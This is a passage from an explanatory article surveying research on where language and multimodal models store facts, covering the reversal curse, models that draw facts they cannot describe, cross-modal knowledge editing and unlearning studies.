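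The loss of the old answers is weak evidence for shared storage, because the training damaged the models more generally. InternVL's score on MME, a broad test of visual understanding, fell from 1,688 to 499 after training on the image versions of the updated facts. The old answers may also have partly survived. In multiple-choice tests, the models did worse on updated facts than on new ones, and Fu and colleagues think the wrong options triggered the remaining old knowledge.

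### Changing the direction instead

A model that learns names from portraits can give many of them when tested on descriptions, whereas a text-only model that learns facts in one direction can usually recall almost none of them in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed the text-only result in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and the description in the same order.

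| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave models a description and asked for the name, the reverse of the order in training, the right name was no more probable than a random one. The models can make this inference when the statement is in the prompt. In a test with real people, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time.

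The key–value picture of an MLP suggests why reversing an association is so much harder than changing the input modality. Training on "A is B" teaches the model to produce B when it receives A. In the simplest case, the key responds to A and the value favours B. The reverse question needs a key for B and a value for A, which this training hasn't created. When the input is a description instead of a portrait, the answer is still the name, so the old entry can still work if the state produced by the description matches the key well enough. The 8 percent result for producing numbers from names fits this account, since the name had never been a cue in training.

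Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, think that models represent the same entity differently depending on its role. In their account, a model represents an entity it reads in the lower layers and an entity it is about to write in the upper layers, without a reliable connection between the two. To test this, they trained small transformers on facts in which every entity had a single learned vector instead of a name made of several tokens. The training data included both directions of some facts and only one direction of others. On the missing directions, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.98. Transformers can therefore learn to reverse facts, but they seem to need a more consistent representation of each entity than ordinary names provide.

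### Training that cures the reversal curse

A model trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides suffers much less from the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether such a model stores a fact once, in a form that works in both directions, or separately for each direction. They compared two training methods. Masked language modelling hides some words and trains the model to predict them. The other method, for ordinary left-to-right models, puts a copy of the sentence with blanks before the complete sentence. The table shows accuracy on reversed questions about facts that the models had trained on in only one order.

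| Test | Masked language model | Left-to-right model with blanks | If training never hides A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary left-to-right training scored close to 0. The last column shows that hiding A in "A is B" during training makes the difference. The model then has to produce A from B, which is the reverse question in a different word order. Models never learned to answer that question if A was never hidden. The second direction apparently needs its own training, as one would expect if the two directions have separate entries.

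Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the MLP activations just before the answer and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two other facts. In the left-to-right model, the probe did no better than guessing when the other fact was unrelated. In the masked language model, it failed mainly when the two facts had the same source, A. They found no simple vector operation that turns a fact into its reverse, and concluded that the models behave as though they store each direction separately.

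The activations are weaker evidence than the training experiment, because a model about to write A should have different activations from one about to write B even if both answers came from the same weights. The probe also detects only linear relationships, and the models were small and handled only text.

The zeros in the last column may also arise because a model doesn't learn to produce words that it never has to predict. In a further test, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained the masked language model on "A is B" without ever hiding B, and the model couldn't complete "A is" with B.

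Wen and colleagues found something similar when they printed each invented person's favourite number on the portraits while training the model only to give names. After 100 passes, the model's error on the name tended to be lower when the portrait showed the right number than when it showed someone else's. The error distinguished right numbers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. The number had become a cue for the name, but attempts to get the model to state the number almost always failed.

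### One entry in two word orders

The study of masked language models leaves open why practice with "blank is B" helps with "B is blank". Both ask for A, but B is on opposite sides of the blank. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, answer this for a transformer with one attention layer. Masked diffusion models produce text by filling in blanks in any order. If the blank is at position i and B is at position j, the amount that B adds to the model's score for A is

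αᵢⱼ · Y(A,B)

where αᵢⱼ is how much attention the blank pays to B, and Y(A,B) is how strongly B supports A as an answer. The positions affect only the attention, because the model uses a common way of encoding position that leaves the content vectors unchanged. Y(A,B) is therefore the same number in both word orders. Training on "blank is B" increases it, and "B is blank" can use the increase as long as the blank still attends to B.

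This is a clear case of two routes leading to the same entry. Y represents storage and α represents access, so low attention could make a second route fail even when the entry is intact. Jeon and colleagues also found signs of the mechanism in LLaDA and Dream, two large masked diffusion models, but their proofs apply only to the simplified model.

It doesn't contradict the evidence for two entries. The support that A gives to B is a separate number, Y(B,A), and the formula doesn't require the two numbers to be equal. The model can use one entry for two word orders and still have a separate entry for each direction of the fact.

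### A second entry without training of its own

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion parameters on facts in one direction. They added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. The model answered about 50 percent of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the added statements. If a model has two entries, one would expect the second route to fail until it gets some training, so this result is an exception.

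Ma and colleagues explain this with another one-layer transformer. A simplified version with one couple, Alice and Bob, shows the idea. The columns stand for the person in the question and the rows for the possible answers:

| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at the bottom left is the fact from training, that Alice's husband is Bob. The other two 1s come from the added statements, and x is the reversed fact, which never appears in training. In this kind of model, training tends to find the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. That sum is lower when the rows and columns resemble one another. For x between 0 and 1 it equals

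√(x² − 2x + 5)

which is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to 2 when x is 1. Training therefore fills in the reversed fact. Without the added statements, the two 1s on the diagonal are no longer required, and the smallest norm leaves x at 0.

The reversed fact has its own place in the matrix, so changing the entry at the bottom left wouldn't change x. The model therefore has two entries by the working definition, although it trained on only one. This analysis uses a heavily simplified model with fixed attention, and the result for the real model doesn't show where its weights hold the reversed facts. Still, the simplified model shows that a correct answer through a second route doesn't prove that the two routes share an entry, even if the model never trained on the fact through that route.

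The same problem affects the experiment with invented people. Training on the image–caption pairs, like training on the statements about Alice's name, didn't require the model to produce the tested facts, but it could recall more of them afterward. The pairs may have helped the model get from a description to the entry it had learned from portraits, or they may have caused training to fill in a second entry for descriptions, which would produce the same scores. The experiments with facts taught by drawing have this ambiguity too, and *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) reports that facts taught this way carry over unevenly to text questions. Wen and colleagues came closer to distinguishing the two explanations by teaching their trained models different names for the same people.

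## Knowledge a model can draw but not describe, and the reverse

In the training experiments so far, researchers varied the cue or the direction of the question, but the model always answered in text. A unified multimodal model can also answer with a picture. Aerni and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 could draw famous film posters far more accurately than it could describe them. They call this *modal aphasia*, after the medical term for an inability to produce or understand language.

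### Film posters from memory

Aerni and colleagues picked nine detailed posters, including those for *The Matrix* and *Back to the Future*. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw each poster and, in a separate conversation, to describe it, both without web search. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a checklist of details for each poster and graded both versions, and the researchers corrected its work by hand. The drawings failed about 6 percent of the checklist items, and the descriptions failed 45 percent. The description of the second Harry Potter poster, for example, has Harry holding a wand instead of a sword and includes Dumbledore, Snape and Malfoy, who aren't on the poster.

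The checklist slightly exaggerates the difference between the drawings and the descriptions. Whenever a drawing or description invented something, the researchers added a requirement that it be absent, such as "Snape should NOT be present". The drawings invented no characters or objects, so these requirements presumably all came from the descriptions, which then failed nearly all of them. In the one grading run for which Aerni and colleagues list full counts, the descriptions failed 35 percent of the checklist without the added requirements, instead of 44 percent with them, and the drawings failed 5 percent without them.

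The result is still narrow because it comes from a single closed system, ChatGPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok couldn't reproduce any of the posters. The researchers chose posters that ChatGPT-5 had memorised well, and when it drew several versions, they graded the most accurate one. OpenAI hasn't published how the system works. Aerni and colleagues argue that its text and images come from shared representations, but they can't rule out a separate image model. If a poster's details are stored only in a separate image model, we would expect text answers to lack them.

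ChatGPT-5 may have invented a plausible poster from what it had read about the story, since Dumbledore, Snape and Malfoy are all in the film. Aerni and colleagues point out that websites usually show a film's title next to the poster, not next to a written description of it. The model may therefore have had few written descriptions of the poster to learn from.

Telling ChatGPT-5 to visualise the poster before describing it didn't solve the problem. But the model couldn't produce an image while reasoning, so this didn't test whether looking at its own drawing would have helped.

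### Faces and patterns taught by drawing

To control what the models learned, Aerni and colleagues trained two open unified models, Janus-Pro and the smaller Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. Each portrait had a different combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. The researchers then gave the models only a name and asked multiple-choice questions about that person's features. Both models drew the features accurately, but their written answers were about a third as accurate, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. The features that a model drew well weren't the ones it described well.

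A second experiment makes it less likely that models draw better than they describe because they memorise whole portraits without learning the features separately. Aerni and colleagues generated 840 simple images that combined a shape, its position, a background colour and a background pattern, and gave every shape, position, colour and pattern a made-up name, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The models trained on 672 of the combinations and could also draw most of the other 168, so they had learned what the individual words stood for. But when asked which real shape a made-up word meant, Janus-Pro chose correctly only about 23 percent of the time, against 14 percent for guessing. It put the shape in the right position in about 97 percent of its drawings, yet did worse than chance when asked what the position words meant.

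The training changed only the backbone, so the models can't have stored the faces in an image decoder that isn't used to produce text answers. The cue can't explain much of the gap either, because the drawing prompt and the question both give the person's name in text.

If an MLP stores associations as key–value pairs, another possible explanation is that the stored value works only for drawing. In the portrait experiment by Wen and colleagues, both routes needed the same value, the name. Here, the typed name could match the same key whether the model is drawing or answering in text, but the two tasks need different outputs. The model was trained only to draw green eyes, so the stored value may make image tokens that show green eyes more likely without doing the same for the word "green". A text answer would then need its own entry. Alternatively, the model may have stored green eyes in a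 form that text could use, but retrieve it only while drawing. Aerni and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations, so their results fit both explanations.

Some of the failure may also come from how the models were asked. In the face experiment, Janus-Pro was trained only on portraits, which may have weakened its general ability to answer questions. Harmon often gave malformed answers, even to multiple-choice questions. But the researchers discarded answers they couldn't interpret, which probably inflated Harmon's text score.

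### Opening the text route

A year later, *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* tested three other unified models using *Knowledge Transfer Probing*. The researchers invented 350 entities, 50 for each of seven kinds of facts, and made about 25 pictures of each entity. The captions named the entity but left out the fact. For example, the model learned to draw "Arvenbrock's jersey" from pictures in which the jersey had the number 10, and was later asked in text, "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" The models also trained on 10,000 unrelated text questions to learn the answer format.

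In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of facts the model drew correctly, and the second is the percentage it answered correctly in text.

| Fact | Guessing in text | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 17 | 20 / 14 | 70 / 16 | 32 / 20 |
| Number of items in a collection | 25 | 42 / 14 | 46 / 24 | 34 / 32 |
| Number on a jersey | 0 | 4 / 0 | 72 / 2 | 88 / 0 |
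| Shape of a badge | 20 | 58 / 10 | 88 / 20 | 98 / 20 |
| Larger country on a map | 50 | 60 / 24 | 24 / 40 | 98 / 68 |
| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Title of a book | 0 | 36 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| Average | 16 | 31 / 9 | 54 / 15 | 61 / 20 |

The evidence for direct transfer from drawing to text is thin, though the researchers describe the transfer as direct but uneven. Only SenseNova-U1 averaged above the guessing rate, largely because it chose the larger country for 34 of the 50 maps. With so many comparisons, one such result could be luck. SenseNova-U1 scored 88 percent for drawing jersey numbers and 0 percent for stating them, which looks very much like modal aphasia.

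The researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the entities, using ten written questions and answers for each. They call this *textual alignment*. *Interleaved image–text alignment* adds training on longer answers about the same half, in which the model reasons in text, draws the entity, reads the fact from its own drawing and then answers. The researchers then tested the models on the other half, whose facts the models had met only in pictures, and required them to answer without drawing anything.

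| Model | Pictures only | With textual alignment | With interleaved alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 9% | 15% | 17% |
| GLM-Omni | 15% | 13% | 27% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20% | 28% | 29% |

BAGEL only improved to the guessing rate of 16 percent, so it may have learned which answers were possible and nothing about the tested entities. For the other two models, the gains came from a few kinds of facts. SenseNova-U1's score on badge shapes rose from 20 percent to 68 with textual alignment and 84 with interleaved alignment, and its score on country sizes rose to nearly 100. GLM-Omni reached 64 percent on shapes and 40 percent on flags, but only with interleaved alignment. No model gave a correct jersey number or book title for the tested entities, although all three had learned to answer most of these questions for the other half of the entities.

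Jersey numbers and book titles have many possible answers, but this can't fully explain the failures. Answers about the fonts' colour hardly improved either, even though there were only six colours.

The study therefore qualifies the earlier result. Without further training, models still answer almost no questions about facts taught by drawing, but for some kinds of facts they can learn to answer without being taught the answers. This would be expected if drawing had stored an entry that text couldn't reach well. But the alignment examples were part of the same training run as the pictures, so they may instead have led the models to store second entries, as the image–caption pairs may have done in the portrait experiment.

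The drawing inside the interleaved answers seems to matter. When the researchers kept these answers but removed the training signal from their images, GLM-Omni's average fell from 27 to 14 percent, about what it scored without any alignment. The additional text alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

The models trained on interleaved answers also did better when they could draw the entity during the test before answering. BAGEL's average rose from 17 to 21 percent, GLM-Omni's from 27 to 41 and SenseNova-U1's from 29 to 35. GLM-Omni gave 36 percent of the jersey numbers, up from none. As with writing the name in questions about photos, a correct answer after drawing shows that the model has stored the fact somewhere, but the model is answering an easier question about a picture it can see.

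The researchers also tested whether the models could state the facts they drew correctly. After interleaved alignment, SenseNova-U1 answered 44 percent of the questions about facts it had drawn correctly and 8 percent of the others. This gap could be a sign that text and drawing share storage, but the comparison mixes all seven kinds of facts, and differences between them could produce the same gap even if text and drawing shared no entries. For example, SenseNova-U1 could both draw and state badge shapes, but before alignment it could do neither with flags.

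### Facts taught in text that don't reach the picture

The reverse experiment is to teach a model a fact in text and then ask for a drawing. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, as part of a test suite called UniSandbox. They wrote profiles of ten invented characters. One, Kaelorix, is a blond boy whose favourite fruit is the strawberry and favourite flower the sunflower. For each character, they trained a separate copy of each model on 40 written questions and answers, and accepted the copy only if it could answer every question about the profile in text. They then gave it only the character's name and asked it to draw the character, the fruit or the flower.

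In a harder version, each copy learned about two characters and had to draw the one who matched a description of their attributes.

| Model | Correct drawings from a name | Correct drawings from attributes |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP3o | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 0% |
| BAGEL | 10% | 0% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 3% | 5% |
| BAGEL, reasoning in text first | 63% | 15% |

All of these copies could state the facts in text, so even the best model had a transfer gap of about 80 points when it drew from a name. BAGEL did much better once it had written the fact down, so its low score can't come mainly from an inability to draw strawberries or sunflowers. Drawing from attributes stayed difficult even then. To use what it knows about a character's looks, the model must first get from the attributes to the name, the reverse of the order in which it learned them.

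Niu and colleagues think BLIP3o did best because it uses learned *queries*, extra vectors at the end of the prompt that collect information from the language model and pass it to the image generator. When they decoded these queries for a request such as "Kaelorix's favourite fruit", words about the character appeared in the middle queries and words for the fruit in the last ones, as if the model had first looked up the person and then the fruit. But the comparison between models is too small to support much of a conclusion. The scores are consistent with 30 drawings from names and 20 from attributes per model, which would put BLIP3o ahead of Qwen-Image by four drawings in total.

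The gap also appears when the model doesn't have to recall a stored fact. Niu and colleagues asked BAGEL to draw quantities given as calculations, such as "3 - 2" erasers. It drew the right number for 7 percent of the one-step calculations, and for 60 percent when it worked out the answer in text first. A similar gap appeared when VLMs had to do arithmetic with a handwritten digit that they could read. In both cases, one part of the network doesn't use what another part can work out.

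BAGEL learned to make part of this connection without writing out its reasoning. Niu and colleagues had it reason in writing before drawing, kept the drawings that BAGEL judged correct, and trained it to produce those drawings directly from the original requests. Its score on one-step calculations without written reasoning rose from 7 to 29 percent.

### Blue apples

The characters in UniSandbox were new, so the image generator had not already learned how to draw them. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead edits facts that models have already learned. It tests, for example, whether an edit that makes a model describe apples as blue also makes it draw them blue. Its benchmark, UniKE, has 2,971 subjects to edit. About a third of the edits change something visible, such as a colour or material, and the rest change a relation with visible consequences,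 such as a person's occupation.

Gao and colleagues edited the middle MLPs of the language model with three methods that build on ideas like ROME's. The drawing prompts mentioned the subject but neither the old nor the new answer, and a large VLM judged whether the picture showed the new answer. The table gives the editing method that produced the best direct drawings in each model.

| Model | Edit works in text | Direct drawing shows it | Model states it when reasoning | Drawing after reasoning shows it |
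|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72% | 10% | 54% | 28% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76% | 19% | 53% | 19% |
| OmniGen2 | 76% | 12% | 59% | 18% |

Direct drawings retained about one eighth to one quarter of the success in text. But the score in the first column is generous, because an edit counts as successful if the model completes the edited sentence with the right first token of the new answer. When the models reasoned about the drawing prompt instead, they stated the new fact only 53 to 59 percent of the time. Text success on visible attributes also fell by roughly 70 percent when the prompt placed the subject in a realistic scene. Much of the loss therefore happens within text, before the model starts to draw. Relative to the facts that the models stated while reasoning, the drawings retained about 30 to 53 percent.

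In text-only recall, the words of the question determine which fact about the subject the model retrieves, which suggests why reasoning can help. The prompt "An apple on a kitchen table" doesn't mention colour, so nothing in it makes the model retrieve the edited colour and pass it to the image generator. If the model first writes that the apple is blue, the word "blue" enters the prompt, and the image generator has learned from many ordinary captions how to draw a blue object.

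Gao and colleagues looked for this difference in the vectors that reach the image generator. For 100 edits made with a method called PMET, they compared the input from the edited model with the input from the original model drawing directly, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. They measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

| Model | Distance, drawing directly | Distance, reasoning first | Gain in correct drawings from reasoning |
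|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 0.018 | 0.154 | 18.6 points |
| OmniGen2 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 4.6 points |
| BLIP3o-4B | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.8 points |

Reasoning helped most in the model where it changed the generator's input most. That fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three models, and adding any text to a prompt would change the prompt's average vector. A better control would add reasoning of the same length that doesn't mention the edited fact.

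Gao and colleagues attribute the weak direct transfer in Ovis-U1 partly to a frozen projection between the language model and the image generator, which reduces the number of dimensions and may filter out the edit. The projection can't be the whole explanation, because the edit barely changed the language model's output before it reached the projection. The output moved by an average distance of 0.003 per token, compared with 0.038 in OmniGen2 and 0.139 in BLIP3o-4B. An edit that changes the answer to a question may have little effect on a prompt that isn't a question.

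Several things could explain why a gap remains even after the model states the new fact. BLIP3o compresses its prompt into a fixed number of queries, which may limit how much the reasoning affects the image. The image generator has also learned from pictures what most apples look like, so it may draw a familiar one despite the prompt. Some facts are also hard to draw or check. The models did poorly with unusual shapes, and with edits that change who created something, since a picture of a work seldom shows its creator. A wrong picture therefore doesn't always mean the edited fact failed to reach the generator.

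By the working definition, the failed direct drawings look like evidence of two entries, because the edit changed the answer in text but usually not in the picture. This is quite plausible for the colour of an apple, since the image generators in these models have their own weights, which the edits didn't touch and which must have learned something about how apples look. It is less clear for a person's occupation, where the edit may have changed an entry that both routes could use but that the drawing prompt never called up.

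### Which concepts transfer

Most of these experiments added or changed facts after the models had learned to draw and write. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead controlled which concepts appeared in each task during training. They trained models both to draw CLEVR scenes of simple shapes and to understand them, by describing them and answering questions. For one concept at a time, such as yellow or sphere, they removed every example from one of the two tasks and tested whether the model could still use the concept in that task. The controls were models trained without the concept in either task.

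Knowledge of colours and shapes didn't transfer in either direction. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects but had never drawn one was no better at drawing them than the control, and a model that had only drawn them couldn't answer questions about them. Knowledge of spatial relations, sizes and the number of objects transferred at least partly from understanding to drawing. From drawing to understanding, only counting improved, and only slightly.

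Han and colleagues describe colour and shape as low-level concepts and the others as structural. The difference may arise because a model can draw a new arrangement from objects and positions it has drawn before, whereas drawing yellow requires a kind of output it has never had to produce. The same problem may affect words, because removing yellow from the understanding task also removed every answer containing the word "yellow". The model may therefore have recognised the colour without having learned to name it. Text-only models show a similar failure with words they never have to predict.

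Drawing a concept did help models learn to answer questions about it later. When Han and colleagues gave the models 2,000 further training steps that included the missing concept, those that had already drawn a colour or shape learned faster than the control, and their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 points higher. Having answered questions about a colour gave no such advantage in learning to draw it, and for shapes the advantage was small.

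This might explain how alignment could open the text route in Knowledge Transfer Probing. The drawings may create a representation that text can use once the model has learned to connect the two. The results for shapes fit that idea well, but those for colours don't. In the CLEVR experiment, earlier drawings helped models learn about colours too, while alignment did almost nothing for the colours of the invented fonts. But in CLEVR the model had to learn a word for a colour it could see, whereas for the fonts it already knew the words and had to remember which colour belonged to which font without a picture.

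### Where the training studies disagree

Han and colleagues also trained models on ordinary photos and text, varying the amount of data for understanding and for drawing. Adding understanding tasks made the models better at drawing, but adding drawing tasks had little effect on understanding. Wu and colleagues, whose three ways of routing tokens appear in the opening section, found that which task helps the other depends on the architecture.

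| | Han and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adding understanding to drawing | Drawing improves | Drawing gets worse if everything shares one set of layers, and better if all visual tokens have their own branch |
| Adding drawing to understanding | Little change | Understanding improves slightly with one set of layers, and gets worse with a visual branch |
| Design that works best | Shared attention, separate MLPs for text and images | A separate branch only for images under construction |
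| When the tasks help each other | When the data are simple | When both need the same knowledge |

Comparing similar designs removes part of the disagreement. The standard model of Han and colleagues gives text and images separate MLPs, so it most resembles the version by Wu and colleagues in which all visual tokens have their own branch. Understanding tasks helped drawing in both.

The two studies still differ on how drawing affects understanding, which changed little in one and fell in the other. Their starting points were different, as Wu and colleagues attached an untrained visual branch to an already trained language model. Han and colleagues also trained their models further on about 7 million instruction examples before testing image understanding, which could have hidden a small loss.

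Wu and colleagues found clearer benefits when understanding and drawing relied on the same specialised knowledge. Training a model to draw and edit geometric diagrams as well as solve geometry problems raised its score on one set of problems from 59.9 to 65.4 percent. Training with written descriptions of the same diagrams instead raised it to 63.6. Drawing also did better than descriptions on two of the three other tests, so most of these results suggest that drawing taught the model something beyond what the additional data provided.

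Another experiment used SVG, a format that stores a picture as code. One task was to write the code for a picture, and the other was to draw the picture from the code. Training on both raised the score for drawing from 80.2 to 86.5 and for writing code from 80.6 to 81.7. The model also got better at answering questions about what a piece of code would look like when drawn, without seeing the picture. Practice in drawing apparently helped with these answers, perhaps because drawing and answering both require the model to work out the picture from the code. By contrast, a model can't work out a person's eye colour from their name, so it has to remember the colour.

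General skills and stored facts may therefore call for different designs. If a model generates images in a separate branch, a fact it learns from drawing could end up in weights it doesn't use for text answers, even if the separation improves both image understanding and generation. BAGEL, which has separate branches for understanding and generation, had the lowest text scores of the three models in the first test of Knowledge Transfer Probing. But it also drew the facts least accurately, and the models differ in many other ways, so the separate branches may not explain its low scores. To test the idea, researchers would need to teach the same invented facts to models that differ only in which layers the two tasks share.

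## Editing or removing an association through one modality

Editing or removing a fact that a model can already recall through both routes is a more precise test of storage than one-sided training. If both routes use the same stored entry, a change made through one should also appear in the other.

The main complication is that a change may block one route to a fact without removing the fact. For example, a model that no longer names Robin Williams's spouse when shown his photo may have learned to answer "I don't know" whenever it recognises him in a picture, while the fact remains stored.

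Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, give a strict standard for erasure, which compares the model with one retrained from scratch without the data in question. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, A the training procedure and U the *unlearning* procedure, which tries to remove the influence of F from a trained model. For every set R of possible results,

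P[A(D without F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The numbers ε and δ set how much the two may differ. If both are 0, unlearning gives exactly the same distribution of results as retraining. The results include the weights and the answers in every modality, so a model that withholds a fact only from photos would fail.

Almost nobody can apply this standard to a large model, because retraining costs too much and the original data are often unavailable. Researchers usually measure how often the model still gives the answer, which can't show whether the association was erased or only blocked.

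### Edits that work with an image and fail without it

*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* reports that an edited model can give the new answer when a question comes with an image, then return to the old answer when the question is only text. To test this, the researchers adapted an existing set of edits so that they could ask for each fact in three ways:

- Text only, as in "What is Cher's birth name?"
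- A photo and a question that doesn't name the subject, as in "What is the original name of the person in the photo?"
- A photo and a question that includes the name.

They tested four existing editing methods and their own repair, DECODE, on three adapter models. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the model produced exactly the new answer, for DECODE and three of the existing methods.

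| Editing method | InstructBLIP, with image | InstructBLIP, text only | LLaVA, with image | LLaVA, text only | Qwen-VL, with image | Qwen-VL, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| SERAC | 100 | 28 | 100 | 27 | 100 | 28 |
| FiNE | 86 | 68 | 97 | 93 | 92 | 80 |
| DECODE | 92 | 96 | 91 | 94 | 98 | 93 |

The researchers say that edits fail whenever image and text are split, but they report only these two scores per model. Their evidence of failure therefore covers text alone, and they don't show that edits fail when the image is the only clue to the subject.

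SERAC has by far the largest gap, but this is weak evidence about how the model stores facts, because SERAC keeps its edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. The classifier apparently fails to recognise most relevant questions when the image is removed. FiNE is more relevant because it changes selected neurons in the model. Its gap ranges from 4 points in LLaVA to 18 in InstructBLIP.

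Plain fine-tuning has almost no gap, but this is weak evidence for a shared entry, because fine-tuning may have made the new answer more likely in many contexts, including the text-only question. It also changed the models' answers to unrelated questions. The similarity between those answers before and after editing was at most 0.32, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.45 to 0.94 for DECODE.

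### What the separate neurons show

The researchers attribute the failures to modality-specific neurons. To find them, they used Pan and colleagues' score, which measures how strongly a neuron at the last token promotes the answer word. They ranked the backbone's MLP neurons separately for each of the three question types and compared the top 50, 100 and 1,000.

In InstructBLIP, the top neurons for text-only questions and for questions with a photo but no name overlapped by only about 2 percent. The overlap between photo questions with and without the name was about 93 percent. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between text and image was around 30 percent, higher than in InstructBLIP.

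Adding a photo to a question that already names the subject surprisingly replaces nearly all the top neurons. The score may reflect the presence of an image more than how the model retrieves the fact. One of the researchers' examples also suggests this. For a question about the country an Angora rabbit comes from, the InstructBLIP neuron they list for text favours words such as "England" and "Germany". The one for the image favours "hole", "golf" and "course", so it is unlikely to store anything about rabbits. In another case, the neuron selected for the fact that a bird is a New World warbler mostly favoured words beginning with "war".

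DECODE selects 20 or 40 top neurons for each modality and adds a learned vector to what each neuron contributes. It trains the text neurons on text-only questions and the image neurons on image questions, one group after the other, with a penalty for changing other outputs. Its good final scores are therefore no evidence of transfer, since it teaches the new answer through both routes. The scores after only one of the two steps are more useful:

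| Model | Neurons and questions used for the edit | New answer, text only | New answer, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text | 89% | 61% |
| InstructBLIP | Image | 87% | 84% |
| LLaVA | Text | 66% | 26% |
| LLaVA | Image | 64% | 89% |

In InstructBLIP, editing the image neurons changed the text-only answer slightly more often than the answer to the image question, although hardly any of these neurons ranked highly for text. If these neurons belonged to a separate entry for images, the text-only answer should have stayed the same. In LLaVA, the edits transferred less well between modalities, especially from text to image.

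Some of this transfer may again come from a general push towards the new answer. The text edit in LLaVA transferred least and disturbed unrelated answers least, with a similarity of about 0.72. The image edit in InstructBLIP, which transferred almost completely, reduced that similarity to about 0.46. Testing similar, unedited subjects would show how much of the transfer is specific to the fact. Even so, the results after one step are more direct evidence about shared storage than the overlap between neurons, and they don't support completely separate stores.

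### New names for the same people

Wen and colleagues taught Gemma-3-4b the names of their invented people from either portraits or descriptions. They then tried to make each model unlearn the names through either images or text, which gave four combinations of training and unlearning.

To make the model unlearn the original names, Wen and colleagues gave every person a completely different name and continued training. They had first tried gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's error on the facts it should forget, but it was hard to tune and badly damaged the model. They measured how far accuracy on the original names fell, relative to its level before this retraining.

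Retraining a model with new names through the modality that had taught it the original ones reduced its accuracy by a similar proportion for portraits and descriptions. Retraining through the other modality reduced accuracy more for the modality used in retraining. When a model had learned the names from portraits and was retrained on descriptions, it lost the original names mainly when tested on descriptions, and its accuracy on portraits hardly fell. When a model had learned from descriptions and was retrained on portraits, recall from portraits weakened more than recall from descriptions.

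The model that learned from portraits is the more informative case because, before the retraining, it could name about two thirds of the people from descriptions. If it had used the same entry for descriptions and portraits, and the retraining had rewritten that entry, it should have lost the old names for portraits too. The retraining more likely created a new association for descriptions or changed how the model processed them, and left the original entry unchanged.

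Retraining on portraits with new names also made the model less accurate at giving the old names from descriptions. This is consistent with descriptions relying on the entry created by training on portraits, but it doesn't prove that they do. The original portrait training could have somehow created a second entry for descriptions, and retraining could have put the new name in that entry too. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether the old association is gone or the new one is just stronger.

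### Forgetting real people and places

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested removing facts that models had already learned. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, has 250 targets, including people, landmarks, films and countries. They kept only targets that two families of VLMs could recognise from both a name and a photo, because a model that never learned about a subject can appear to have forgotten it.

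Each fact comes in two forms. One question asks for Taylor Swift's place of birth, for example, and the other shows her photo and asks for the place of birth of the person in the image. The passages for unlearning also come in both forms, and the researchers used different photos for unlearning and testing. They compared four methods:

- Gradient ascent makes true passages about the target less likely.
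- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a false passage to the true one.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) suppresses the true passage without offering an alternative.
- Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the target with a phrase such as "I don't know."

Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 85.1 percent of the text questions about the targets and 82.6 percent of the image questions. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell when the researchers updated all its weights. In each pair, the first number is the drop on the targets, and the second is the drop on related people, places and things the model was supposed to remember.

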